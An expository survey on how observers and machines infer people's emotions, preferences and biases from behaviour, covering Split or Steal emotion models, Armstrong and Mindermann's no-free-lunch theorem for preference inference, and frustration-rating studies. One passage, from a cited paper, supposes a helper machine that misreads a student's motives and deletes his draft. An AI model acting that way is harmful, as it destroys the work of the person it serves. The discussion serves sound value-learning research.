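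The televised game is "Split or Steal", from the British show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk to each other and then secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, use the example of Arthur and Bella, who play for 100,000 dollars:

| Arthur | Bella | Arthur gets | Bella gets | What observers predict for Arthur |
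|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | 50,000 | 50,000 | Joy, relief and gratitude |
| Splits | Steals | 0 | 100,000 | Disappointment, envy and contempt |
| Steals | Splits | 100,000 | 0 | Mostly positive emotions, with more guilt than if he had split |
| Steals | Steals | 0 | 0 | Mostly negative emotions, with more regret than if he had split |

Arthur ends up with nothing in two of the four cases, but observers expect him to feel differently in each. The formula for the prize wheel uses only the amount of money and the expected amount, so it cannot represent what Arthur did or what Bella did to him. Houlihan and colleagues built a model with three modules to account for these actions.

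**Inferring preferences.** The first module works out what Arthur values and expects from his choice, using inverse planning. Stealing never earns Arthur less than splitting, whatever Bella does, so a player who cared only about money would have no reason to split. In reality, contestants split about half the time. The model therefore gives Arthur three values, each with its own weight:

utility = *w*₁ × v(money won − money expected) − *w*₂ × v(amount ahead of Bella) − *w*₃ × v(amount behind Bella)

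The function v is roughly logarithmic, so an extra thousand dollars matters less when the pot is large. Arthur doesn't know what Bella will choose, so he averages the utility over her two options, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is.

In the model, he also cares what viewers would infer about his values from each choice, and three more weights set how much he cares. If he splits, the model infers that he probably cares less about money and more about fairness to Bella than if he had stolen. It also infers that he expected her to split. People who saw the same choice drew similar conclusions.

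**Computing appraisals.** When Arthur learns what Bella chose, the second module evaluates the result from his point of view using four kinds of comparison: how much he got of what he valued, how this differs from what he expected, what he would have got if Bella had chosen differently, and what he would have got if he had chosen differently himself. Suppose the pot is 1,000 dollars and Arthur splits because he is 80 per cent sure that Bella will too. He expects 0.8 × 500 = 400 dollars. If she steals, he gets nothing, 400 dollars less than he expected. He would have got 500 dollars if she had split, but still nothing if he had stolen.

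This example leaves out the weights and the logarithm and covers only money. The model makes similar comparisons for fairness and reputation, which gives 19 appraisals in all. Reputation may help explain the regret that observers predict when both players steal. Splitting would not have won Arthur any money in that case, but the audience might have thought better of him.

The third module turns the appraisals into ratings for 20 emotions. It learned how much each appraisal contributes to each emotion from 554 people's predictions of how players in different games would feel, rather than from definitions written by the researchers. In the learned weights, gratitude rises when a player wins more than he expected, and also when his opponent could have exploited him but didn't. Envy rises when he ends up further behind than he expected, and also when his opponent could have prevented it. Because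 each appraisal has a name, a reader can see why the model predicts envy for one player and regret for another, which gives more information about the cause of a bad feeling than a happiness score does.

### From the average player to a particular one

To test the model, Houlihan and colleagues asked another 1,512 people to predict the emotions of 20 specific players. They compared the model's ratings with people's using a measure similar to a correlation, but one that also falls when the model's ratings are consistently too high or too low. The full model scored 0.854. When the researchers removed fairness and reputation, so that only money mattered, the score fell to 0.663. When they left these in but stopped the model from learning about a player's values from his choice, it scored 0.762.

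The full model captured the main differences between the four results, including envy when a player splits and his opponent steals, and guilt when he steals from someone who split. The version based only on money mostly failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also did poorly on joy. Observers thought that a player who shared the pot would feel about as much joy as one who stole it, although the thief took home twice as much.

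The full model was clearly weakest at predicting surprise. Observers rated nearly every result as surprising, so their ratings gave the model little variation to learn from. It did learn that players are most surprised when they split and the opponent steals. The list of emotions included annoyance, fury and disappointment, but not frustration.

This model has no equivalent of the loss aversion in the prize-wheel study, because its function v treats gains and losses of the same size equally. The model still fits well, but Houlihan and colleagues do not report a version that weights losses more heavily, so its score doesn't show whether onlookers give losses extra weight in this game.

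Predictions about individuals were much harder. The 20 players each had a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city council member about to run for the state senate. Observers thought the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of and would feel more envy if he split and his opponent stole. The researchers then tested whether the model could predict how the emotions people expected from each player differed from those they expected from an unspecified player. The full model scored only 0.439, compared with 0.116 for the version that considered only money and 0.089 for the version that could not learn from a player's choice.

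Even the score of 0.439 depended on observers' ratings of what each player valued and expected. The researchers gave the model these ratings, so it did not have to infer the engineer's character from his photograph and job. The observers also disagreed about how to adjust their predictions for many of the players, and the model did better on the players for whom they agreed. The average reaction to a result appears fairly easy to predict, but it is much harder to predict how one person will differ from that average, which is necessary for working out what is frustrating a particular player.

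### Losing ground and losing hope

A player can be upset because she is far from her goal or because she no longer expects to reach it. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, separate the two. Unlike the models of onlookers, theirs is meant to describe how a feeling arises in the person who has it. It calculates how good or bad an agent feels at each moment by adding two parts:

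feeling = distance part + hope part

The distance part is negative until the agent reaches its goal, and it is more negative when the goal is farther away or more important. It becomes positive when the agent arrives. The hope part is the probability that the agent's best available action will lead to the goal, multiplied by the goal's importance.

In one simulation, an agent walks down a corridor towards a goal five steps away. At each step it has a 90 per cent chance of moving forward and a 10 per cent chance of falling into a trap. At the start, its chance of reaching the end is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and one step from the end it is 90 per cent. The researchers ran one version in which the agent registers its progress and another in which it only registers whether it has arrived. If the goal has an importance of 1, the formulas give these values for an agent that falls at the last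 step:

| Version | Part of the feeling | One step from the goal | In the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers progress | Distance | −1 | −8 |
| Registers progress | Hope | 0.9 | 0 |
| Registers only arrival | Distance | −5 | −5 |
| Registers only arrival | Hope | 0.9 | 0 |

Hilpert and colleagues call a drop in the distance part "loss" and a drop in the hope part "disappointment". Loss has a broader meaning in loss aversion, where any result below the reference point counts. When the agent that registers progress falls into the trap, it experiences both loss and disappointment. The other agent experiences only disappointment, because it never registered that it was getting closer.

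The distinction could help find the source of a frustration. A chess player who blunders her queen in a winning position loses both her advantage and her hope of winning. One who learns before the first move that her opponent is a grandmaster loses hope but no pieces. The model also implies that a player who never had any hope can't be disappointed, which fits the idea from 1939 that frustration requires an expectation of success. But her distance from the goal still makes her feel bad throughout the game, so the total score alone would not distinguish her from a player who has just lost hope.

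The size of the numbers means little so far. The distance can be as large as 8 but the probability cannot exceed 1, so loss outweighs disappointment mainly because of the scales the researchers chose. They also chose the value for the trap. They tested the model only in simulation and say the next step is to compare its predictions with people's reports or physiological responses.

### Asking the player

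The prize-wheel and split-or-steal studies had no players whose actual feelings could be compared with the predictions. The people who spun the wheels were stick figures, and Houlihan and colleagues made up their test games by combining pots and choices. They state that they did not test whether the observers or the model were right about anyone's feelings, and they cite evidence that people predict others' emotions accurately in some situations and make systematic errors in others.

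There is independent evidence that prediction errors matter to the person who experiences them. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge et al., 2014) describes earlier findings that brain cells that release dopamine signal the difference between expected and actual rewards in both animals and people. The study itself repeatedly asked participants "How happy are you right now?" during a task with rewards. Checking the weights from the prize-wheel study would require similar reports from real players, who might mind a shortfall of 20 dollars more than onlookers expect, or forget it by the next spin.

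Observers' beliefs about emotion also vary. In *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019) note that beliefs about the causes and effects of emotions such as shame differ between cultures, and also between individuals, depending on mood or mental illness. A model fitted to one group of observers may therefore disagree with another group, even before its predictions are compared with the player's own report. Ong, Soh and colleagues add that appraisals in a gamble may be simple calculations, but that appraisals in general are much harder to represent.

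Houlihan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a program used people's ratings of 6,000 real-life events on 25 appraisals to predict which of 14 emotions the person involved had reported. It was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing, so the appraisals carry a lot of information. But people had supplied the appraisals, and a machine that only sees a chess player close her app would have to infer those as well.

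## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The food-truck model assumed that the student usually takes the best route to what he wants, and the models of game players assumed that people want money, fairness or a good reputation. Without such assumptions, even unlimited observation would not reveal what a person wants. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this problem at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates this with a story about an alien. He and Sören Mindermann also proved a theorem that explains why the alien goes wrong.

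### An alien studies humans

The alien is clever and means well. She notices that people say one thing in public and another in private, and that they talk differently when upset than when calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak in public and with strong emotion, so she concludes that humans are too. She treats calm, private remarks as a social convention.

She finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise a powerful man in public and mock him behind his back, but they also go out of their way to serve him, so their behaviour fits the praise. She decides that they mock him to bond with friends. When someone calmly writes that strong emotions are authentic, she takes it as a rare admission of the truth. Emotional speech is full of contradictions, but she has theories to explain them, and by those theories the contradictions in calm speech are worse.

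Suppose the alien watches the chess player from the earlier example shout in a crowded café that she will never play again. That evening, the player quietly tells her sister that she loves the game and is annoyed about one careless move. Most people would use the quiet remark to work out what frustrated her. The alien would disregard it and conclude that the player has come to hate chess.

People would probably try to correct the alien by explaining her mistake calmly, away from the crowd. She gives the explanation no weight because it is calm and private. But she politely agrees, since she thinks humans do this in calm conversations, so people may take a long time to realise that she hasn't changed her mind.

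They might then make the same point in public and with feeling. But others in the crowd will contradict them, and she has no reason to believe one speaker over another. The outburst also sounds odd to her because the people who staged it had planned it calmly and in private. She then adds to her theory that an emotional public statement of a calm private thought is no more sincere than the thought itself. This addition is true, as Armstrong points out, but it makes her harder to correct.

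A better explanation of how people judge each other's sincerity might help the observer, but people can't easily give one because they don't know exactly how they do it. Much of what they tell her will be vague or wrong, which gives her another reason to dismiss it. Silent observation would not help either, because she ignores the calm, private settings where people do most of their careful thinking about what they want. Armstrong gives this as one reason anthropologists take part in a community's life instead of only asking its members questions.

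The alien's confidence is a weak point in the story, since a careful observer might remain unsure which kind of speech to trust. She could also test this by looking for facts that people have a motive to lie about, such as whether they cheated at chess, and checking whether their public or private statements are true more often. But cheating can leave a record to check against, while a preference, like a feeling, doesn't. The alien is also not completely wrong, since people sometimes say in anger what they mean and would otherwise hold back. Armstrong is not sure that the problem is unsolvable. He thinks a few key assumptions and a lot of observation might be enough, but the assumptions may have to be stronger than people expect.

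### Many preferences for one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner, *p*, turns the reward function into a policy:

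*p*(R) = π

The planner includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows her whole policy, and so can predict everything she will do. The observer still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced that policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy.

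Take a chess player who loses every game. In one position she has three possible moves, which win, draw and lose, and she plays the losing one. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | Reward for the winning, drawing and losing moves | How she chooses | Her move |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 1, 0, −1 | Takes the move with the lowest reward | Losing |
| To lose | −1, 0, 1 | Takes the move with the highest reward | Losing |
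| Nothing in particular | 0, 0, 0 | Makes this move whatever the rewards are | Losing |
| To make exactly this move | 0, 0, 1 | Takes the move with the highest reward | Losing |

The planner in the top row is an exaggerated version of a bad player. A realistic one would be more complicated, and might overlook threats from knights or get careless when tired, but it would still produce losing moves from a wish to win.

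These explanations imply different things about what frustrates the player. Defeat blocks her goal if she wants to win but achieves it if she wants to lose. If she wants to make exactly the moves she makes, she gets the highest possible reward every time. An observer who accepted that explanation could never conclude that her own mistakes had frustrated her.

Further observation can't show whether someone who loses a game meant to lose. If someone offers her 100 dollars to win and she loses again, she may be a poor player, or she may want to lose more than she wants the money. Her policy already includes her response to every possible offer, so no experiment on her behaviour would add anything. But if the observer knew she was rational, watching her in enough different situations would narrow down her preferences.

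Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes another example. A simple agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button. The switch might override what the agent wants, as forced brain surgery would. It might instead free the agent from a constraint, or change which button gives it pleasure. All three descriptions fit, even though the observer knows the agent's complete program. The same doubt arises when a user begins playing ten games a night after a chess app starts sending reminders.

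Inverse planning gets around the problem by assuming a planner. The food-truck model used a formula with β = 2.5 to calculate how probable each step was, given the student's desires. If β were −2.5 and every expected utility had the opposite sign, the formula would give exactly the same probabilities. In general, an observer who wants to use Bayes' rule has to add up the possibilities for every planner:

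P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, *p*) × P(*p*)

The last term is the probability of each planner before the observer sees any behaviour. Without it, the observer can't calculate how well a reward function explains the policy.

Someone who tries to help a person without knowing what she wants can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm as regret, the difference between the most reward the person could have received and what she received. They cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the helper does, the regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour. For instance, a coach who makes a losing player stronger would be working against her if she wants to lose.

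### Why the simplest explanation fails

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The explanation "she wants to win but plays badly" sounds simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

A planner and a reward function that reproduce the player's behaviour together determine her policy, so a program that describes them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The odd explanations are close to this minimum. Once the policy has been written as a program, it takes only a few more lines to add that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does. Reversing an explanation takes two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner, so the explanation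 that she wants to lose and is good at it is almost as simple as the explanation that she wants to win and plays badly.

A sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects someone's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need to give the strength of the bias for each product and person, while an explanation that assumes people want to pay whatever they pay can leave this out.

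*Preferences and biases, the information argument* points out that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, so the rest must come from another source. One reader objected that behaviour also contains a lot of information unrelated to preferences. This is true, but the extra information doesn't help an observer distinguish preferences from mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved only part of this argument. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this with examples. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language where the sensible explanation is a single character. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, although nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's essay, writes that the proof does not clearly extend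 to the methods that keep machine-learning models simple, though he thinks those methods would probably fail too.

A commenter on the essay argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. He had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he thought it safe to discard any explanation on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that rejecting one absurd explanation is easy, but a huge number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The commenter answered that a single test can reject large numbers of them at once, and the two never fully agreed. The commenter is right that the theorem does not rule out learning preferences with the help of assumptions. But his test relies on knowing that people rarely want to stab themselves, which watching one man make a sandwich does not establish.

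The computer scientist Stuart Russell used a chess example to question the theorem's practical importance. Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to think he was trying to lose. Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but says he has won against his young daughter while trying to lose, because she missed the chances he gave her. People can tell these cases apart because they know what a public match for 700,000 dollars means. A machine has to acquire that knowledge too, because the paper alone doesn't show that dollars are worth more than Monopoly money.

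### Borrowing people's judgements

To infer preferences, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people often agree about what others want, so they must share such assumptions.

Armstrong proposes to use this agreement. *Humans interpreting humans* gives three statements that most people would accept:

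- Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you.
- Someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans.
- A close friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you.

A person would usually accept other people's judgments of their preferences and rationality. Armstrong explains this by arguing that people use similar mental machinery to judge each other, and much of the same machinery to judge themselves. He turns this into a normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's real preferences and rationality.

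This would explain the alien's mistake, since she also interpreted others with the machinery she uses to understand herself, but hers was built for a different species. The assumption also favours the ordinary explanation of the losing chess player, that she wants to win, because most people would give it. However, people's agreement can be informative without being correct. If they share a mistaken idea about how losers feel, their agreement will make the mistake look well supported. How far observers agree about frustration is a question for experiments. One commenter also doubted that agreement between humans would give an outsider enough information. Two people may both know that one of them is angry, but a non-human observer would still have to find out whether the anger was a passing tantrum, a joke or a serious threat.

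The machinery is also hard to use because most of it is inaccessible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do easily can be very hard to describe as a procedure. Armstrong sees three ways to give a machine this machinery: spell it out, point to where it is in the brain, or teach it through labelled examples.

A full account would take far more than three statements about anger, drink and secrets. Each statement would need exceptions for actors, boxers and people who blush easily, and those exceptions would need further exceptions.

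Looking inside the brain can reveal more than behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that he can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting very confidently. She decides to stay in, which ends the hand. If she wants money, she may have judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him with a big win, she may have judged from his confidence that he will beat her. The two rewards are opposites, yet both lead to the same action.

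If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that works only if the names in the program mean what they appear to mean, and brain cells have no names. Some readers found it hard to accept that a perfect copy of a person's brain would not settle the question, since the person knows what she wants and the copy must contain that knowledge. Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation of a system, so someone still has to say which brain activity counts as wanting.

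### Whether labelled examples are enough

Labelled examples are the most practical of the three routes. A researcher could collect thousands of episodes, ask people to label what each person wanted and felt, and train a network on the labels. With enough of them, even the alien would learn which kind of speech to trust. The labels provide the extra information that an observer needs according to the theorem, so this result would be consistent with it.

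The meaning of a label is less obvious. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of a language model's answers shape how it behaves. Coyne distinguishes three roles for the people who label examples. They may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide the matter themselves. He notes that developers rarely say which role they intend. The choice matters a great deal for frustration, because the chess player's own account can show that a label is wrong if the label is evidence about how she feels, but not if the labellers have the authority to decide.

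Suppose 100 people each lose a game of chess, ten of them on purpose to please a child. Labellers who see only the moves mark all 100 as having wanted to win. A network that reproduces every label gets a perfect score but is wrong about those ten people, and training it on more examples labelled the same way would only make it more confident.

An observer can also misjudge a person's preferences by assuming that she sees the situation as the observer does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes someone moving through a grid in which notches make one of two goals reachable. If she pays no attention to the notches, she heads for the other goal. An observer who assumes that she understands the whole grid concludes that she prefers that goal, although she may have wanted the one she didn't choose more. The paper proposes inferring her preferences and her understanding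 of the situation together. An observer could likewise think a chess beginner is indifferent to a valuable pawn when she would have taken it if she had known the rule that allowed it.

### Writing the biases into the model

If researchers know how people tend to go wrong, they can include those errors in the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away loses value according to this rule:

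present value = reward / (1 + *k* × *d*)

The number *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1, 100 dollars today is worth 100 to her and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the 100. When both payments are a month away, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and 110 dollars in 31 days about 3.4, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the 100.

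In the main example from Evans and colleagues, someone sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Their model can explain this as a failure to foresee temptation. Another person, who knows that she will be tempted, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers then gave the model three episodes in which a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. It assigned a probability of 59 per cent to her preferring the café, while a model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

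Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent thought that she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split despite the apparent close agreement with the model. The share of people who choose an answer is also not the same as the probability that one observer assigns to it. Written explanations from another experiment are better evidence. When 71 people explained a path in their own words, most mentioned something that the model could represent, such as a false belief that a noodle shop was open. The model and the participants also agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation.

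The theorem still applies to this model. Evans and colleagues chose to treat a sudden wish for a doughnut as a temptation and the earlier plan as the real preference. Many people would agree, but someone else could say that the person likes doughnuts more when she can smell them. The researchers also measured success against human judgement, and called finding a better standard a priority.

When a machine infers preferences from behaviour, assuming the wrong human bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that he underestimated the work. A model that allows only for impatience might instead infer that he enjoys writing late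 at night, and a machine trying to help him might then delete his draft so that he could write it again.

A person's mistakes can make her preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person must choose a path near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her path doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer can infer from her path which reward is larger, but only if it already knows that she is an optimist.

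### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner as well as the reward. Because the theorem shows that this is impossible without assumptions, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also tried two alternatives for a second assumption, either that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is fairly close to rational.

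They used simulated people, who moved through random grids of 14 by 14 squares in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve types, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and half of the types also made random errors. The researchers scored each method by letting a perfect planner pursue the rewards it had inferred. A score of 100 means that the planner collected as much true reward as possible:

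| Method | Average for all twelve types | Perfectly rational type | Rational type with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes random errors | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network that learns the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts near rational, then learns planner and rewards | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
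| The same network without the rational start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect rationality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

The network without a rational starting point scored close to zero, as the theorem would suggest. Nothing in its thousands of examples favoured the right combination of planner and reward over its opposite.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helps, but that a neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit. Their results support this for the perfectly rational type, where the exact calculation scored about ten points more than the learning methods, but not throughout the table. The exact calculation failed almost completely when a rational person made random errors, and its average was well below that of both learning methods. An exact planner is therefore better only when its assumption about the person is roughly right.

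It is difficult to find tasks in which real people's goals are known. A researcher might assume that players in a tournament want to win, learn how each of them tends to blunder, and then use this to interpret their casual games. But assuming that the players want to win is a normative assumption. Shah and colleagues also admit that people may have different biases in different kinds of task, so knowing someone's biases in chess might be of little help in understanding how she plans her work.

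### Inferring values from other values

Much of what people care about never affects their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx does not want one in his, but he has never had to run away from one. He is just as sure that the French president's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because he infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

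The inference works because people value many things for what they lead to. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu, so an observer who knows that she wants to avoid flu can predict that she will value the vaccination, and one who sees her get it can infer the reason. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome by adding its value in itself to the difference it makes to other outcomes, as the person sees it:

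value of vaccination = own value + (expected value with vaccination − expected value without it)

Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying healthy is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 10 per cent with the vaccination and 40 per cent without it. The expected values are −1 with it and −4 without it, so the vaccination is worth 3 to her, even if it has no value in itself. If she believed she was immune, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

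De Font-Reaulx objects that an ordinary utility function would record only the 3, not the reason for it. Understanding a frustration often requires knowing that reason. The chess player who wanted her rating above 1,500 tonight may have needed it to enter a tournament. An organiser who accepts late entries could then solve her problem, while another game against an easy opponent might not. The organiser couldn't help if she wanted the rating to impress her brother.

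This method still needs some values to start from, as well as the person's beliefs about what leads to what. It also assumes that her values fit together rationally, which is an assumption about her planner. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for a man who smokes because he wrongly believes it is nearly harmless. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. The two may behave identically, but information about health risks could change what the first wants, while the second already wants to stop.

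Some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences, and that some of their values can't be compared on a single scale. A woman who plays chess with her brother may want to beat him and also want him to enjoy the evening. If she has never decided which matters more, there is no ranking for even a perfect observer to discover.

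### What human text can supply

People have already written down a great many labelled examples of what they feel and why. A post on a chess forum might read, "I threw away a won game and I'm furious with myself," which gives the event, the feeling and the reason. Armstrong has argued that language models absorb people's normative assumptions from text like this. He asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, about two chess scenarios. It answered that Kasparov wanted to win a match for a large prize, but that he probably cared more about encouraging his daughter when he played against her. Two easy examples are little evidence of how often such a model is right, but nobody had to program the difference between a prize match and a family game.

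*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine which understands human concepts might need only the instruction to read a collection of psychological research and take it as roughly true. A reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions. The reply was that it would not, but that it would probably come closer than other approaches.

The alien could read the same forums and psychology journals and still interpret them as calm writing. A language model has an advantage over the alien because it doesn't start with another species' customs. Human text is also full of remarks about who is lying, showing off or just being polite, so a model can learn how people usually judge sincerity. But it will learn the judgements of the people who write most. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations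 for the same behaviour. The assumptions a network learns may also be as inaccessible as people's own.

Armstrong's main reservation is that a language model works with descriptions, which somebody has to connect to the world. When the chess player closes her app, the phone records only a tap on the screen. Describing the tap as "She quit in disgust after a blunder" already states the motive the machine is supposed to infer, while "the session ended at 18.42" omits nearly everything that would help infer it. A machine can learn likely reasons for closing a chess app from text, but not why this woman closed hers tonight, unless she has written about it. Even then, the machine has to judge, as the alien did, whether she meant what she wrote.

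## How far observers agree about who is frustrated

Armstrong proposed treating people's judgements of one another as evidence of what those people want. How useful this is for frustration depends on how consistent people are, and "consistent" can mean three things here. Suppose several friends watch the chess player lose a game:

- Observers are consistent with each other if her friends agree about whether she is frustrated.
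- The people they observe are consistent with each other if she shows frustration in the same way as other players, so that someone who can read them can also read her.
- One person is consistent across settings if she reacts to a lost game much as she reacts to a missed train or an argument at work.

A machine that learns to detect frustration from observers' labels depends on those observers agreeing. A detector meant for strangers also depends on different people showing frustration in similar ways. One that learns a single user's habits depends on that user behaving similarly from day to day.

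### A game opponent that gets frustrated

In *I Feel I Feel You*, Melhart, Yannakakis and Liapis (2020) reversed the usual roles and asked people to judge the frustration of a machine. The machine's program stores a number called frustration, which changes how the machine behaves. The researchers could therefore compare people's judgements with a known value without assuming that the machine felt anything.

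Their game, MAZING, is a one-minute contest in a maze seen from above. The player scores points by shooting at a computer-controlled agent or by throwing bombs that leave patches of fire. The agent wanders until it sees or hears the player, then chases them. The player loses points if caught.

The agent's frustration rises when something makes the player harder to catch, such as a bullet hitting the agent or the player slipping out of sight. It falls slowly while the agent searches. A frustrated agent moves and turns faster, sees farther but within a narrower angle, and takes more risks with fire. These changes help it at first, but when frustration is high, its movements become jerky and it notices almost nothing. Melhart and colleagues modelled this behaviour on earlier observations of frustrated players, who rushed forward and paid less attention to their surroundings.

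Each of 20 players faced four agents. One had no frustration, and the others stayed in a low, middle or high range. After each game, the player watched a recording and continuously rated how frustrated the agent seemed. The researchers divided the games into three-second windows, 1,570 in all, and compared the ratings with 53 measurements of the game and the player's face. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation based on rank order:

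τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.24 means that two measures put 62 of every 100 pairs of windows in the same order and 38 in the opposite order.

| Measurement | Correlation with how frustrated the agent seemed |
|---|---|
| Player's score | 0.240 |
| Agent searching for the player | 0.176 |
| Agent chasing the player | 0.169 |
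| Agent's remaining health | −0.154 |
| Distance between agent and player | −0.141 |
| Agent's frustration in the program | 0.048 |
| Agent taking a risky path | −0.002 |
| Joy on the player's face | 0.002 |
| Anger on the player's face | 0.001 |

The players' ratings had almost nothing to do with the agent's frustration in the program, and correlated more with the score. This may have been sensible, since an agent that keeps getting shot is failing at its goal, and the program also counts each hit as frustrating. But the score measures the player's success as well as the agent's trouble, so we can't tell from the correlation whether players reasoned about the agent's situation or were influenced by their own success. The score also tends to climb during a game, so it would correlate with any rating that drifted upwards over the minute.

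Players' ratings of frustration differed most clearly from the program's values when the agent was searching. The designers treated searching as a rest, during which frustration fades, but players tended to rate a searching agent as more frustrated.

Melhart and colleagues concluded that players judged the agent mainly by thinking about the game, with little influence from their own emotions. The evidence that emotions had little influence is weak. The researchers used software to estimate players' feelings from webcam footage, because they thought asking players to rate their own feelings might affect their judgements of the agent. If the software misread the players' faces, their emotions could have mattered a great deal without showing up in the correlations.

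The experiment gives only indirect evidence about agreement between observers, because each player rated only their own games. Melhart and colleagues trained a model on 18 players' data and used it to predict which of two moments the other two players would rate as more frustrated. Over ten splits, it was right 67.5 per cent of the time with the game measurements, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the facial measurements did not help. So the players shared some cues, but a large part of their judgements was either personal or based on something the researchers didn't measure. All 20 were experienced gamers, and a more varied group might agree less.

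The players' apparent mistakes may also be partly due to the agent not looking frustrated. In preliminary comparisons, ratings did not differ much between games against agents with low and high frustration. Melhart and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the agent's frustration for this study and could not validate it.

### The same answer for different reasons

An observer's own knowledge can also influence what they think someone else will do. In *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022) had 60 people watch an agent search a maze for a book. The agent did not know where the book was, but two-thirds of the observers had seen it. When the agent reached a junction, the observers had to predict which way it would turn.

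Observers who had seen the book more often predicted that the agent would turn toward it, although the difference could have been due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in how they explained their predictions. People who had seen the book mostly drew on their own knowledge or habits ("It was where the book was"), while people who hadn't seen it more often considered what the agent knew or had done before. Two observers can therefore predict the same turn for different reasons, and two observers who both call someone frustrated may likewise have different ideas about what is frustrating her.

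### Frustrated people who smile

In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) studied faces in two experiments. In the first, 15 employees of a large company told a figure on a screen about one of their most frustrating experiences and one of their most delightful. The researchers encouraged them to show the feeling in their face and voice.

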